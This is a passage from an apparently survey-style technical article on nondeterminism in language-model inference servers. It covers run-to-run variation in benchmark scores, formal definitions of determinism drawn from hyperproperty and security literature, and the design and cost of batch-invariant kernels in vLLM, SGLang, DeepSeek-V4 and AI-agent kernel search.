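| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 |

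Yuan and colleagues summarize the top-left figure, a standard deviation of 9.15 points across twelve results, as up to 9% variation in accuracy. This understates the spread, because the best and worst results must be at least 17 points apart to produce that standard deviation. A reader who saw only those two scores might well think they came from different models.

The figure is also very high for 30 problems. If each answer were independently as likely to be right as wrong, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, the maximum for independent answers. An estimate from twelve configurations is imprecise, but either a large share of the answers were about equally likely to be right or wrong, or many of them changed together. Judging by the answer lengths, the token limit could have caused many to change together. Yuan and colleagues cut reasoning models off at 32,768 tokens, and a configuration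 that happened to produce longer reasoning might have pushed several answers past the limit at once. Their published averages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. Scores on a longer test should vary less, but the problems are also easier, so averaging explains only part of the difference. Running the models in FP32 removed the spread on AIME'24 and left at most 0.37 points on the other two benchmarks in the main results. FP16 was less dependable, and for one reasoning model it did worse than BF16 on AIME'24.

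Output length matters in itself because some researchers try to train models to reason more briefly and report average length among their results. If a comparison covers only a few problems, the effect of a method that shortens answers by a thousand tokens each could be hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the GPU.

Agents' scores also vary between runs, even on larger benchmarks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using three models and two agent programs. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and six points is 30 problems. These figures measure the total variation between runs and don't isolate rounding, but all of that variation affects a comparison of two agents based on one run each.

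Adding questions to a test helps average out changes that go in both directions, but it only measures a consistent shift more precisely. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites an earlier study by Chodavarapu and Xu in which cached and recomputed decoding differed in accuracy in a consistent direction under most conditions. Neither its own tests nor a concurrent study by Lorup reproduced that bias. The models and questions differed, and Chodavarapu and Xu did not check that each method reproduced its own results, so the disagreement is unresolved. Larger shifts can have causes other than the order of addition. *Same Request, Different Answer* also mentions benchmark scores that moved by as much as 16.6 points when only the serving software changed, and a bug report in which a faulty interaction with vLLM's prefix cache cut accuracy from about 78% to 60%.

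### When the answers become data

Economists and other social scientists now use language models to turn documents into numbers for regressions, for example by rating how optimistic a company's annual report sounds. In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) trace variation in sentiment classifications of corporate filings through to the regression results, and conclude that researchers should treat model outputs as draws from a distribution rather than fixed measurements. Kim shows that in financial research, scores from a single run can make regression coefficients unstable and produce spurious statistical significance. Both studies include deliberate sampling as a source of variation, so they don't show how much variation rounding alone would cause.

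Random differences between runs can bias a regression even when they barely change the average score over many filings. Suppose a researcher records x = s + e, where s is the sentiment score that a model typically gives a company's filing and e is the random deviation in one run. The estimated effect of x on an outcome y, such as the company's later share return, is the slope cov(x, y)/var(x). If e is unrelated to both s and y, it leaves the covariance unchanged on average but raises the variance from var(s) to var(s) + var(e), so the slope shrinks towards zero. If var(e) is a tenth of var(s), the slope comes out about 9% too small, and collecting more filings doesn't correct it.

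If the model's score is the outcome instead of the explanatory variable, random deviations make the slope less precise without shrinking it. In either case, the estimate varies somewhat between runs, so a coefficient that is barely statistically significant in one run may not be significant in the next.

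## How is determinism stated as a formal requirement?

A formal determinism requirement must specify which runs to compare, what may vary between them and how closely their outputs must agree. "Same input, same output" is too vague to test a server against because it leaves these choices open. The experiments described so far chose differently, comparing logits, wording, correctness or regression coefficients while varying the batch, the cache or the hardware. Security researchers had worked out most of the ideas needed for a formal requirement by 2009, while trying to stop programs from leaking secrets.

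### Why a single run can't violate determinism

If a server completes "The sky looks" with "blue", that run alone doesn't show whether the server is deterministic. A single run can violate many other software requirements. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that must not write to the network after reading a file. A log with a read followed by a write proves a violation. Clarkson and Schneider call the record of one run a trace and a set of allowed traces a trace property. A system satisfies a trace property if every trace it can produce is in the set.

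Determinism cannot be stated as a set of allowed traces. A server that always answers "blue" and a server that always answers "clear" are both deterministic, so the set would have to contain the traces of both. A nondeterministic server that sometimes answers "blue" and sometimes "clear" would then also pass, because each of its traces is in the set.

A requirement can exclude the third server only if it applies to all of a server's possible runs together. Clarkson and Schneider call such a requirement a hyperproperty. Formally, it is a set of sets of traces, in effect a list of acceptable systems. Another of their examples is a one-second limit on the mean response time over all runs.

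Determinism is easier to refute than the rule about response times. A few slow runs don't prove that the mean is too high, since enough fast runs could still bring it down. But if the same request produces "blue" in one run and "clear" in another, nothing that happens later can make the server deterministic, and an observer doesn't have to wait for the answers to finish. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every violation shows up in a finite set of finite runs, and a 2-safety property if two runs are always enough to show a violation. Other safety hyperproperties need more runs. For example, if a system splits a secret into ten shares and must never output all ten across its runs, a violation may take ten runs to show.

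Matching runs are weak evidence of determinism. In Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman experiment, 8 of 1,000 runs diverged from the rest at one point in the output, so two runs picked at random would have agreed there about 98% of the time.

Two runs are enough to show a violation of determinism, so determinism of one system reduces to an ordinary trace property of two copies running side by side, which is that the copies never disagree after receiving the same input. Clarkson and Schneider prove the general result, which reduces a k-safety property to a trace property of k copies. In *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner (2025) puts observational determinism, the security version of the requirement, in the class of hyperproperties that takes the least computation to check. A system with n states has n² pairs of states, so a program can check every pair if the system is small.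 Nobody can do this for a language model server, because a single gigabyte of KV cache can be in 2 to the power of 8 billion states.

### Observational determinism

In *Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security*, Zdancewic and Myers (2003) study multithreaded programs that handle secrets. An attacker sees only the public values and should learn nothing about the secret ones. This is hard to guarantee because a scheduler decides when each thread runs.

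One of their examples has three threads. The first sets a public variable to true, the second sets it to false, and the third copies a secret bit into it. The variable can end up true or false whatever the secret is, so a rule that only requires the set of possible outcomes to be independent of the secret would accept this program. But if the scheduler tends to run the third thread last, the final value usually equals the secret.

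Zdancewic and Myers therefore adopted a stricter rule, which they credit to earlier work by McLean and Roscoe. If an observer who sees only public values can't tell two starting states apart, the runs from those states must also look the same to that observer. The program then appears deterministic to the observer. Its threads may still run in varying order, as long as the observer can't detect the difference.

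This rule also continues to hold when the scheduling policy is restricted. Clarkson and Schneider prove that if a system satisfies a safety hyperproperty, so does any system whose possible executions are a subset of the first system's. If a server is deterministic under every schedule it allows, it stays deterministic when an operator caps the batch size or switches off caching, provided that the resulting schedules were already allowed. The rule about possible outcomes can fail under such a restriction, as it does when the third thread always runs last.

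To enforce the rule, Zdancewic and Myers require programs to fix the order of any two accesses to the same memory location if at least one is a write. Atomic adds on a GPU would break this condition, and a reduction in a fixed tree would meet it. The condition isn't enough for a language model server, though, because the reduction order can still change with the batch size.

### The rule as a formula

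HyperLTL, a logic introduced by Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, can express requirements of this kind because its formulas can refer to several runs at once. Horak, Coenen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results*, write observational determinism in a form equivalent to

∀π ∀π′: □(in(π) = in(π′)) → □(out(π) = out(π′)).

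Here π and π′ are runs, ∀ means "for all", and □ means "at every step". The formula means that for any two runs, if the public inputs match at every step, the public outputs also match at every step.

Horak and colleagues illustrate the formula with a machine that does nothing until a public signal arrives. If a secret signal is present then, the machine permanently turns on one output; otherwise, it turns on another. Two runs can receive the public signal at the same step with the secret signal present in only one of them. These runs have the same public inputs throughout but different outputs, so the machine violates the formula.

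Nondeterministic behavior can satisfy the formula when inputs keep arriving. Suppose two agent sessions start from the same prompt, but the model issues different commands at token 50 and the replies to those commands differ too. The inputs no longer agree at every step, so the condition before the arrow is false and the pair satisfies the formula, even though the outputs differed before the inputs did. Finkbeiner, Rabe and Sánchez (2013) avoid this problem with a version that requires outputs to match until the public inputs differ. Finkbeiner, Haas and Torfah (2020), in *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties*, show that a closely related version is a 2-safety property, where a violation consists of two finite runs with the same inputs so far but different outputs. For a single request, the versions are equivalent because the user supplies all the input at the start.

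### Other people's requests as the secret

On a language model server, the public inputs are one user's prompt and sampler state (the seed and anything else the choice of tokens depends on). The public outputs are the logits and tokens for that request. Other users' requests correspond to the secrets. Batching, prompt chunking and the reuse or eviction of cached values, all of which may vary, correspond to thread scheduling.

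Under this mapping, a failure of determinism is also a flow of information. If an answer changes with the other requests in the batch, whoever receives it could in principle learn something about those requests. Usually they could learn little more than how many there were, except in mixture-of-experts models with capacity limits. For example, Bao and colleagues studied a kernel whose number of splits depends on the batch size. With that kernel, a user who knew which logits each split count produces for a given prompt could tell a batch of 8 from a batch of 16.

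Clarkson and colleagues' logic can also state a limit on the leak. For a deterministic program with a uniformly distributed secret, the leak is at most n bits if no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public input all give different outputs. The Feynman prompt produced 80 different answers. If the secret is the traffic on the server, and is assumed to be uniformly distributed, those answers rule out a limit of six bits, which would allow at most 2⁶ = 64 different outputs. Six bits about how busy a server was would be harmless in most settings.

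The dependence also lets other users influence an answer. Usually they can change only the rounding, but some caching methods give them much more influence. *Vosti* cites HijackKV, an attack on servers that reuse cached values at new positions in a text. The attacker's text can affect the answer to another user's request through the cache.

Observational determinism doesn't stop every leak, since it covers only what a program outputs and not how long it takes. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a loop that counts down from a secret number, whose running time depends on the number even though its output doesn't. Language model servers have similar leaks. PromptPeek, another attack cited in *Vosti*, reconstructs other users' prompts from the order in which a server with a shared prefix cache handles requests. The attack could work even on a server that produces identical bits every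 time.

### A definition for language model servers

The HyperLTL formula compares two runs step by step, which is too strict for a server. If a busy server produces a token one step later than an idle one, the outputs at that step differ, even if the finished texts are identical. Bartocci, Henzinger and colleagues point out in *Hypernode Automata* (2023) that Zdancewic and Myers's original definition avoids this problem because it ignores how long a public variable keeps a value and allows one run to be further along than the other. For each public variable, the sequence of changes in one run must be a prefix of the sequence in the other.

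*Vosti* adapts this idea to language models in Definition 2.1. The definition fixes a configuration W, which contains the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. At each step, the server may produce an output record for any number of requests. A record is a pair (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the exact bit pattern of all the logits and y is the chosen token.

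An execution starts just after the server admits the request and before that request has any output. The server may be in any state it can reach under W, so it may already be processing other requests or hold cached values from earlier ones. The per-request view is the list of that request's records in order. It leaves out the request's identifier, its place in the batch, the steps at which the request had no output, and other requests' records.

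An inference system is deterministic under this definition if the following holds for all finite executions T₁ and T₂ with the same W, and for all newly admitted requests r₁ in T₁ and r₂ in T₂. If r₁ and r₂ have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, then

view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁),

where ≤ means "is a prefix of". *Vosti* calls two such views prefix-comparable. As far as both runs have got, their logits must agree in every bit and their tokens must be the same.

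Dropping silent steps works better for text than Zdancewic and Myers's approach of ignoring consecutive repeats. If only the tokens were visible, their approach would make "ha ha ha" equivalent to "ha".

The next table shows three greedy decoding runs on the prompt "The sky looks" with the same W. Each cell gives the chosen token and its logit. All other logits are identical across the runs.

| Engine step | Run 1, alone | Run 2, with one other request | Run 3, with seven other requests |
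|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "blue", 2.0 | no output | "blue", 1.9921875 |
| 2 | "and", 3.25 | "blue", 2.0 | "and", 3.25 |
| 3 | "clear", 1.5 | no output | "clear", 1.5 |
| 4 | finished | "and", 3.25 | finished |

Runs 1 and 2 pass because the two records in run 2's view match the first two in run 1's, and silent steps don't count. Runs 1 and 3 fail, although both produce "blue and clear". Their first records differ by one rounding step, since 1.9921875 is the closest BF16 value below 2, so neither view is a prefix of the other. These two runs are enough to show that the server isn't deterministic.

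The definition covers every pair of runs because comparing each run with one short reference can miss a mismatch. A view containing only "blue" is a prefix of both "blue and" and "blue today", but those two aren't prefix-comparable. Zdancewic and Myers note the same problem with their own relation. If all pairs pass, all views of the same request are prefixes of one sequence, which depends only on W, the prompt and the sampler state, and not on the server's load.

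Sending the same prompt twice in one batch is a poor test for another reason. Many standard kernels are position-invariant but not batch-invariant, so the two outputs can match in every batch and still both change when the batch size changes.

### Which conditions may vary

The strictness of the definition depends on what W contains. If W included the full schedule and everyone's requests, most of today's servers would already meet the definition. Three published requirements differ in what they count as part of W.

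| Requirement | What must be the same in both runs | What may vary | What must then agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Target request, deployment and a "canonical plan" for the request | Other requests' schedules, if compatible with the plan | All logits, bit for bit, at every step |
| *CoRun* | Prompt, seed, model, hardware, software and tensor parallelism | Other requests, batch positions and arrival order | The complete output |
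| *Vosti* | Configuration W, prompt and initial sampler state | Everything else, including caching and chunking | Logit bits and tokens, as far as both runs have got |

Qi and colleagues' requirement is the narrowest, because it doesn't apply to a run that departs from the plan. That limit can be sensible if the server can always keep to the plan. But a customer who knows only that a provider promises "bitwise reproducible logits" would need to ask which schedules the promise covers.

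### What a deterministic server may still do

*Vosti*'s definition doesn't require a server to make progress. If the server admits a request and never answers it, the view is empty. An empty list is a prefix of every list, so a server that never answers any request counts as deterministic.

Two runs may also stop at different points, so one may end after 8 tokens and another may continue to 1,024, as long as the first 8 records match. Bartocci and colleagues describe a stricter variant of observational determinism, by Huisman, Worah and Sunesen, which requires both runs to have the same number of changes of value. The equivalent for a language model would be to require finished answers to have the same length. Users who need whole answers to be repeatable would want this as well.

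Determinism also doesn't require the answers to be right. *Vosti* gives the example of an engine that always returns zero for every logit and always chooses token number zero. This engine is deterministic even though it never runs the model. An engine that makes the same mistake in its attention layers every time would also meet the requirement, so a proof of determinism still leaves the need to check that the engine implements the model.

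The definition compares only runs with the same W, so it does not require outputs to match after a provider changes the hardware or software. Two machines can each be deterministic and still always produce different outputs from the same input.

### Would "close enough" do?

Most users never see the logits, so another option is to require only the same tokens. Runs 1 and 3 in the table would then pass. This requirement is still exact, and two runs can still show that a system violates it, but it ignores differences in the logits that matter for some purposes. *Vosti* mentions reinforcement learning, where a trainer compares the serving engine's probabilities with its own, and speculative decoding, where the server uses probabilities to decide whether to accept tokens proposed by a faster method. Guaranteeing the same tokens while letting the logits vary is also difficult, because the server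 needs some way to catch the near-ties, such as the reruns in Gond and colleagues' system.

The requirement can instead allow logits to differ between runs by at most a tolerance ε. Suppose ε is 0.01 and three runs give these logits for the next token.

| Run | "blue" | "clear" | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.000 | 1.985 | "blue" |
| B | 1.992 | 1.991 | "blue" |
| C | 1.984 | 1.997 | "clear" |

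Runs A and B are within the tolerance of each other, and so are B and C. But A and C are not, because their logits for "blue" differ by 0.016. Closeness is not transitive, so a tolerance can't be used to sort runs into groups that count as the same. Even if every run is within ε of a reference, two of them can be 2ε apart. Because bitwise equality is transitive, comparing one of 1,000 equal-length answers with the other 999 is enough to show whether all 499,500 pairs match.

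B and C also show that two runs can be within the tolerance and still produce different tokens. No rule for choosing the token can prevent this at any tolerance above zero, unless it always chooses the same token. Suppose a rule gave the same token for any two sets of logits within ε of each other. Any set of logits can be turned into any other through a series of changes no larger than ε, and the token would stay the same at each change, so the rule would choose the same token for all possible logits.

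Switching to a tolerance also undermines proofs about whole answers. Qi and colleagues and *CoRun* both prove token by token that whole answers are identical. If the text so far and the cached values are identical, the next logits are too, so both runs choose the same token and enter the next step in the same state. With a tolerance, this argument can fail at the first near-tie, where a small difference in logits can change which token is chosen.

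A tolerance can still give a well-defined requirement if it applies only to steps where both runs have the same preceding text. Auditors can ensure this by feeding a recorded answer back into the model, then comparing the logits at each position. The requirement is then a form of robustness, which Finkbeiner describes as a guarantee that disturbances don't push a system far from its expected course. However, somebody has to choose ε. If it is too small, a run can fail because of harmless rounding, and if it is too large, a slightly different model may pass.

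Bitwise equality needs no such choice, but it can reject differences that have no effect. Floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero, which compare as equal but have different bits. Under *Vosti*'s definition, a logit that changed from one to the other would be a violation.

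## How do batch-invariant kernels work, and what do they cost?

A batch-invariant kernel adds up each token's numbers in the same order in every batch. *CoRun* illustrates the trade-off with rows of four numbers on a GPU with two processors. An ordinary kernel splits a row in half when the batch has only one row, but keeps each row whole when the batch has four. A batch-invariant kernel has to treat both batches the same way. Always splitting adds needless work combining partial sums in large batches, while never splitting leaves a processor idle in small ones.

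Thinking Machines Lab applied this idea to a whole forward pass in September 2025. The operations that need changing are normalization, matrix multiplication and attention. Operations that handle each number separately, such as applying a function to each entry of a matrix, usually need no change because they don't add numbers together. The order of addition may still depend on the request itself, for example on the length of its text, because the request is the same in every run.

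### Normalization and matrix multiplication

The usual form of normalization, RMSNorm, divides a token's vector x by the root of the mean of its squared entries and multiplies the result by learned weights w:

yᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n).

Only the sum of squares needs special handling. The batch-invariant kernel assigns each token's row to a single core (a streaming multiprocessor), which computes the whole sum. In a larger batch, each core processes several rows in turn, and the order of addition within each row stays the same. If there are fewer rows than cores, an ordinary kernel would split the rows to keep every core busy. Thinking Machines Lab suggests leaving the spare cores idle, since a small batch finishes quickly.

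For matrix multiplication, the lab used one kernel configuration for all shapes, with a fixed tile size and no split-K. The kernel must also use the same instruction at every batch size, because GPUs multiply matrices with special instructions that each process a block of numbers, and different instructions can add the products within a block in different orders. Ordinary libraries switch to an instruction that processes smaller blocks when the batch is small, and the fastest kernels for a single row usually don't use these instructions at all.

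Without split-K, small batches can leave cores idle. This is less of a problem for language models because their weight matrices are usually wide and so produce many tiles. The lab measured a performance loss of about 20% compared with cuBLAS, a significant part of it at very small batch sizes.

### Attention

Attention is harder to make batch-invariant because its sums grow longer with every token, and the server may process the tokens in one pass or several. The output for the 1,000th token must be bitwise identical whether the server computes it in prefill, together with the 999 tokens before it, or in decode, with those 999 already in the KV cache.

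Some attention kernels handle cached and new tokens separately, which is an obstacle to batch invariance. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. The cached tokens fill two and a half blocks and the new ones fill one and a half, so the kernel needs five blocks, two of them half empty. If all 128 tokens were new, they would fit exactly into four blocks, and the sums would be grouped differently. The solution is to write the new keys and values into the cache before attention starts, so that the kernel always reads one continuous list.

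The other obstacle is that kernels often split the list into pieces during decode to keep the GPU busy. Write sᵢ for the score that the new token gives to earlier token i, and vᵢ for that token's value vector. For piece j, the kernel computes

mⱼ = max sᵢ, lⱼ = Σ exp(sᵢ − mⱼ), oⱼ = Σ exp(sᵢ − mⱼ)·vᵢ,

where the maximum and the sums cover the tokens in that piece. If m is the largest of the mⱼ, the attention output is

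Σ exp(mⱼ − m)·oⱼ / Σ exp(mⱼ − m)·lⱼ,

where both sums run over the pieces. With exact arithmetic, the cuts could go anywhere. With rounding, moving a cut changes which terms the kernel adds together first, and it can also change the maximum that the kernel subtracts from each score.

Suppose an ordinary kernel splits a request's 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces when the server is quiet but two when it is busy.

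| Rule for splitting | Quiet server | Busy server |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pieces depends on the load | 250 + 250 + 250 + 250 | 500 + 500 |
| Every piece has 256 tokens, except the last | 256 + 256 + 256 + 232 | 256 + 256 + 256 + 232 |

Always using four pieces would make the two columns match, but the cuts would move if the server later recomputed token 1,000 as part of a 2,000-token prefill. Each piece would then have 500 tokens, so the sum for token 1,000 would have one cut, after token 500, instead of three, after tokens 250, 500 and 750. With 256-token pieces, the cuts come after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases. Generating another token lengthens the last piece to 233 tokens and doesn't move the earlier cuts.

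To measure how much its kernels slowed inference, the lab sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Standard vLLM finished in 26 seconds. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42. The lab had put little effort into optimization, leaving room for others to reduce these times.

### SGLang's deterministic mode

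Twelve days after the lab's article appeared, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang. It uses the lab's matrix multiplication kernel and supports three sets of attention kernels. Two of them, FlashInfer and Triton, split the cache into fixed-size pieces, while FlashAttention 3 doesn't split it in this mode.

LMSYS also had to change how SGLang splits long prompts into chunks. In its example, two prompts of 6,000 tokens each are waiting, a chunk holds up to 8,192 tokens, and the attention kernel works in pieces of 2,048. Standard SGLang fills the chunk with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. This cuts the second prompt 144 tokens into its second 2,048-token piece, and the position of the cut depends on the length of the first prompt. The deterministic mode takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest of the chunk empty.

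To test the mode, LMSYS ran 50 trials on the model Qwen3-8B and counted the different outputs for each prompt.

| Test | FlashInfer, standard | FlashAttention 3, standard | Triton, standard | All three, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt at varying batch sizes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Three prompts, short and long, in mixed batches | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 2 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 for each |
| Beginnings of one long text, with 1, 511, 2,048 and 4,097 tokens | 5, 8, 18, 2 | 4, 4, 10, 1 | 5, 4, 13, 2 | 1 for each |

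The deterministic mode always gave a single output. But the standard mode also did so in two of its 24 cases, so passing one such test is only modest evidence of determinism. LMSYS ran these tests with prefix caching off for FlashInfer and Triton, whose support for it was unfinished.

At launch, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models and was deterministic on at most two GPUs. Two GPUs need no special handling because a + b and b + a are equal even with rounding. With four, the order in which the partial results are added can change the sum.

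### vLLM and DeepSeek-V4

By October 2025, vLLM had basic support for batch invariance too, according to *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* (2025), vLLM's public list of the remaining work. The vLLM documentation still labels the feature a beta. Its requirements once listed only NVIDIA's H-series and B-series chips, but the mode now also runs on older NVIDIA GPUs and on AMD and Intel hardware, and a version exists for Huawei's Ascend chips. The developers have validated it on dozens of models, including mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. With tensor parallelism, the mode adds the GPUs' partial results in a fixed order and processes large inputs in fixed-size chunks.

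On some GPUs, vLLM's batch-invariant mode now lets the tile configuration vary with batch size, which the lab's original recipe avoided. This is safe if every permitted configuration gives the same bits, but developers can't easily tell from the code which ones do. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) compared configurations by running them. In one mixture-of-experts model, 18 configurations of the expert layers all gave the same results as the one that SGLang's deterministic mode uses. In another test, two attention tile widths gave different values for 31 of 32 log-probabilities.

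DeepSeek built batch invariance into its kernels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on its model of that name, explains that the company wanted bitwise agreement between training and inference, partly to make faults easier to trace. For decoding, it assigned each sequence to one multiprocessor instead of splitting the cache in the usual way. This can leave most multiprocessors idle in the last round of work. On a GPU with 114 multiprocessors, a batch of 120 equally long sequences would occupy all of them in the first round, then leave 108 idle while the last six sequences were processed.

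DeepSeek therefore wrote a second decoding kernel for that last round. It spreads each sequence over several multiprocessors, which exchange data directly, but it adds values in the same order as the first kernel. Different numbers of processors can follow the same order, so (a + b) + (c + d) gives the same bits whether one processor computes it or two. A server can then switch between the kernels according to load without changing any answer.

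For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek replaced cuBLAS with its own library, DeepGEMM, and dropped split-K in most cases. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead of batch-invariant decoding as negligible and states that the new matrix multiplication matches or beats ordinary split-K in most major scenarios. Its description of the kernels includes no timings for either claim, but later measurements by Xin and colleagues make the matrix multiplication claim credible.

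### How much slower is a deterministic server?

Gond and colleagues measured how much slower the early kernels were. For one of the large matrix multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B, the lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, while cuBLAS reached 527 trillion. The lab's normalization kernel took up to 50% longer than SGLang's standard one, and a Python version that SGLang used took up to seven times as long.

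Much of the gap in matrix multiplication came from the particular kernel rather than from batch invariance. Gond and colleagues note that the lab's kernel didn't use newer hardware features that cuBLAS relies on, such as dedicated units for moving data. Xin and colleagues later put DeepGEMM and their own fixed-order all-reduce into otherwise standard SGLang. Together, these kernels added 0.6% to the GPU time per output token for one model and 2.8% for another.

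Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode lowered SGLang's offline throughput by 24 to 36% over whole workloads, so the same work took 32 to 56% longer. LMSYS had reported similar increases in running time, from 24 to 46% with FlashInfer and FlashAttention 3, with an average of 34%. It contrasted this average with the lab's 61.5% (42 seconds against 26), but the workloads differed. The lab's requests produced about 100 tokens each, and those in LMSYS's tests produced at least 1,024, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better software.

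When one request needs a deterministic answer, every request in the batch slows down, because they all go through the same batch-invariant kernels. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang generated 931 tokens per second for 11 requests in standard mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, throughput dropped to about 415 tokens per second.

Users of a busy server can see a larger slowdown than these throughput figures suggest, because requests start to queue. With 12 requests arriving per second, the median request took 4.64 seconds in deterministic mode and 2.15 in standard mode. With 18 per second, the median request took 10.6 seconds instead of 2.84, and the slowest 1% took more than 71 seconds instead of 17.4.

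SGLang has improved since then, so the 24 to 36% loss is out of date for a small model on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested this setting again in 2026 with a newer version of SGLang and a different variant of the same GPU. Median latency was only 39 to 49% higher in deterministic mode than in standard mode. Their offline results imply that throughput was about 17% lower on the chatbot conversations, where Gond and colleagues had found a 36% loss.

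Larger deployments still pay much more, as the last three rows of the table show.

| Measured by | Deterministic mode | Models and hardware | Cost relative to standard mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | SGLang, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, one GPU | 24–46% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 2025 | 8 billion parameters, one GPU | 24–36% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 2026 | 8 billion parameters, one GPU | 39–49% higher median latency |
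| *CoRun* | vLLM, 2026 | Three large models | Up to 74% lower throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang, 2026 | 30 and 70 billion parameters, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34 times the latency per output token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM, 2026 | 30 and 70 billion parameters, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3 times the latency per output token |

*CoRun* reports that a vLLM decode step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels and 88.4 with batch-invariant ones. In a model with 235 billion parameters, each of four groups of matrix multiplications added between 8.6 and 19.2 milliseconds per forward pass, while attention added 14 milliseconds and normalization only 0.2. In separate tests of single matrix multiplications, the batch-invariant kernel took up to 36 times as long as the standard one. The overhead grew with the length of the sums and shrank as the output got wider, as expected from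 a kernel that can't use split-K.

The highest ratios in the table overstate how much the kernels themselves slow inference. Some come from runs in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could serve them, so the queue kept growing. On five multi-GPU deployments of SGLang, a single decode step took 1.36 to 2 times as long in deterministic mode as in standard mode. The vLLM figures may be slightly out of date, because Xin and colleagues list the tree all-reduce from NVIDIA's communication library among the mode's slow components, whereas vLLM's current documentation describes custom all-reduce kernels with a fixed order.

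Most of the slowdown is avoidable. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, is also batch-invariant, but it keeps faster kernels and fixes how the server chooses among them. Its latency per output token was only 1.04 to 1.17 times the standard latency.

Determinism doesn't seem to make the answers worse. Xin and colleagues gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to two models at three levels of load. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the models produced the same text at every load and solved 93.6% and 94.7% of the problems, each within half a percentage point of the same model's results in standard mode. In standard mode, the wording changed with the load on 790 problems for one model and 484 for the other, and the final answer changed on 33 and 16.

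Batch invariance also takes more labor. Gond and colleagues object that it forces developers to maintain a second set of kernels and tune it for each model and type of hardware. AI agents that write GPU kernels could take over some of this work, but only if the kernels they write are batch-invariant.

### Kernels written by AI agents

Developers usually accept an AI-written kernel if it is fast and its results match a reference within a tolerance. A kernel whose output varies in the last bits depending on the batch can easily pass both tests. In October 2026, Bao and colleagues made batch invariance an additional condition. They found batch dependence in 19 of 83 released kernels, and attention kernels were the worst, with at least half failing.

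Their tool, BIEvolve, checks each candidate kernel in two ways while the agent is still searching for a fast one:

- A program reads the source code and traces whether the batch size, or anything computed from it, can affect a protected setting such as the number of splits.
- A test runs one input alone, then places the same input in larger batches and compares its output bit by bit.

A kernel that fails either check goes back to the agent with an explanation, such as the line where the batch size affects the number of splits. The tool measures speed only after a kernel passes both checks and the usual comparison with the reference.

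Bao and colleagues tried this with three agent programs, all using Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, on a set of tasks weighted towards attention. The table counts only final kernels that matched the reference within the tolerance.

| Agent program | Batch-invariant, ordinary search | Batch-invariant, with BIEvolve | Share of speedup kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Search | 75.7% | 97.4% | 86.4% |
| Iterative Agent | 48.6% | 89.2% | 87.7% |
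| Evolve Agent | 78.4% | 89.2% | 102.0% |
| All three | 67.6% | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Almost a third of the kernels from ordinary searches were not batch-invariant, including more than half of the Iterative Agent's. Requiring invariance reduced the average speedup by about 8%. The reduction was larger, 14%, on tasks where the ordinary search had ended with a batch-dependent kernel, which suggests that some of those kernels were fast partly because they adapted to the batch. Each use of BIEvolve involved a new search, so luck probably explains some of the differences in speed, including the Evolve Agent's slight gain.

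The loss might shrink with longer searches. On nine tasks where an ordinary search had produced a batch-dependent kernel, the best speedup from BIEvolve searches rose by 26% over the last five rounds, compared with 6% for the ordinary searches.

On 100 kernels with confirmed violations and 100 without, BIEvolve caught 83% of the violations by reading the code and 55% by running the kernels. Together, the two checks caught 92% and wrongly rejected 2% of the kernels without violations. Reading the code can miss a dependence hidden inside a library call, and running a kernel reveals a violation only if the test triggers it. For example, the attention kernel whose number of splits depends on the batch size doesn't split when requests average fewer than four pages of cache. A test with three pages per request would give identical bits at every batch size, so the kernel would pass.

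## Can a server keep its fast kernels and still be deterministic?

A server can control the batches its standard kernels process instead of switching to batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 and the system in *CoRun* do this, and MarginGate is designed to reduce the overhead of LLM-42's method. These systems rely on the position invariance of most standard kernels, which give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of fixed shape.

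### Why a fixed shape is enough

*CoRun* states position invariance as a formula. Let Fₙ be a kernel that processes a batch X of n rows, and let P be any reordering of the rows. The kernel is position-invariant if

Fₙ(PX) = P Fₙ(X),

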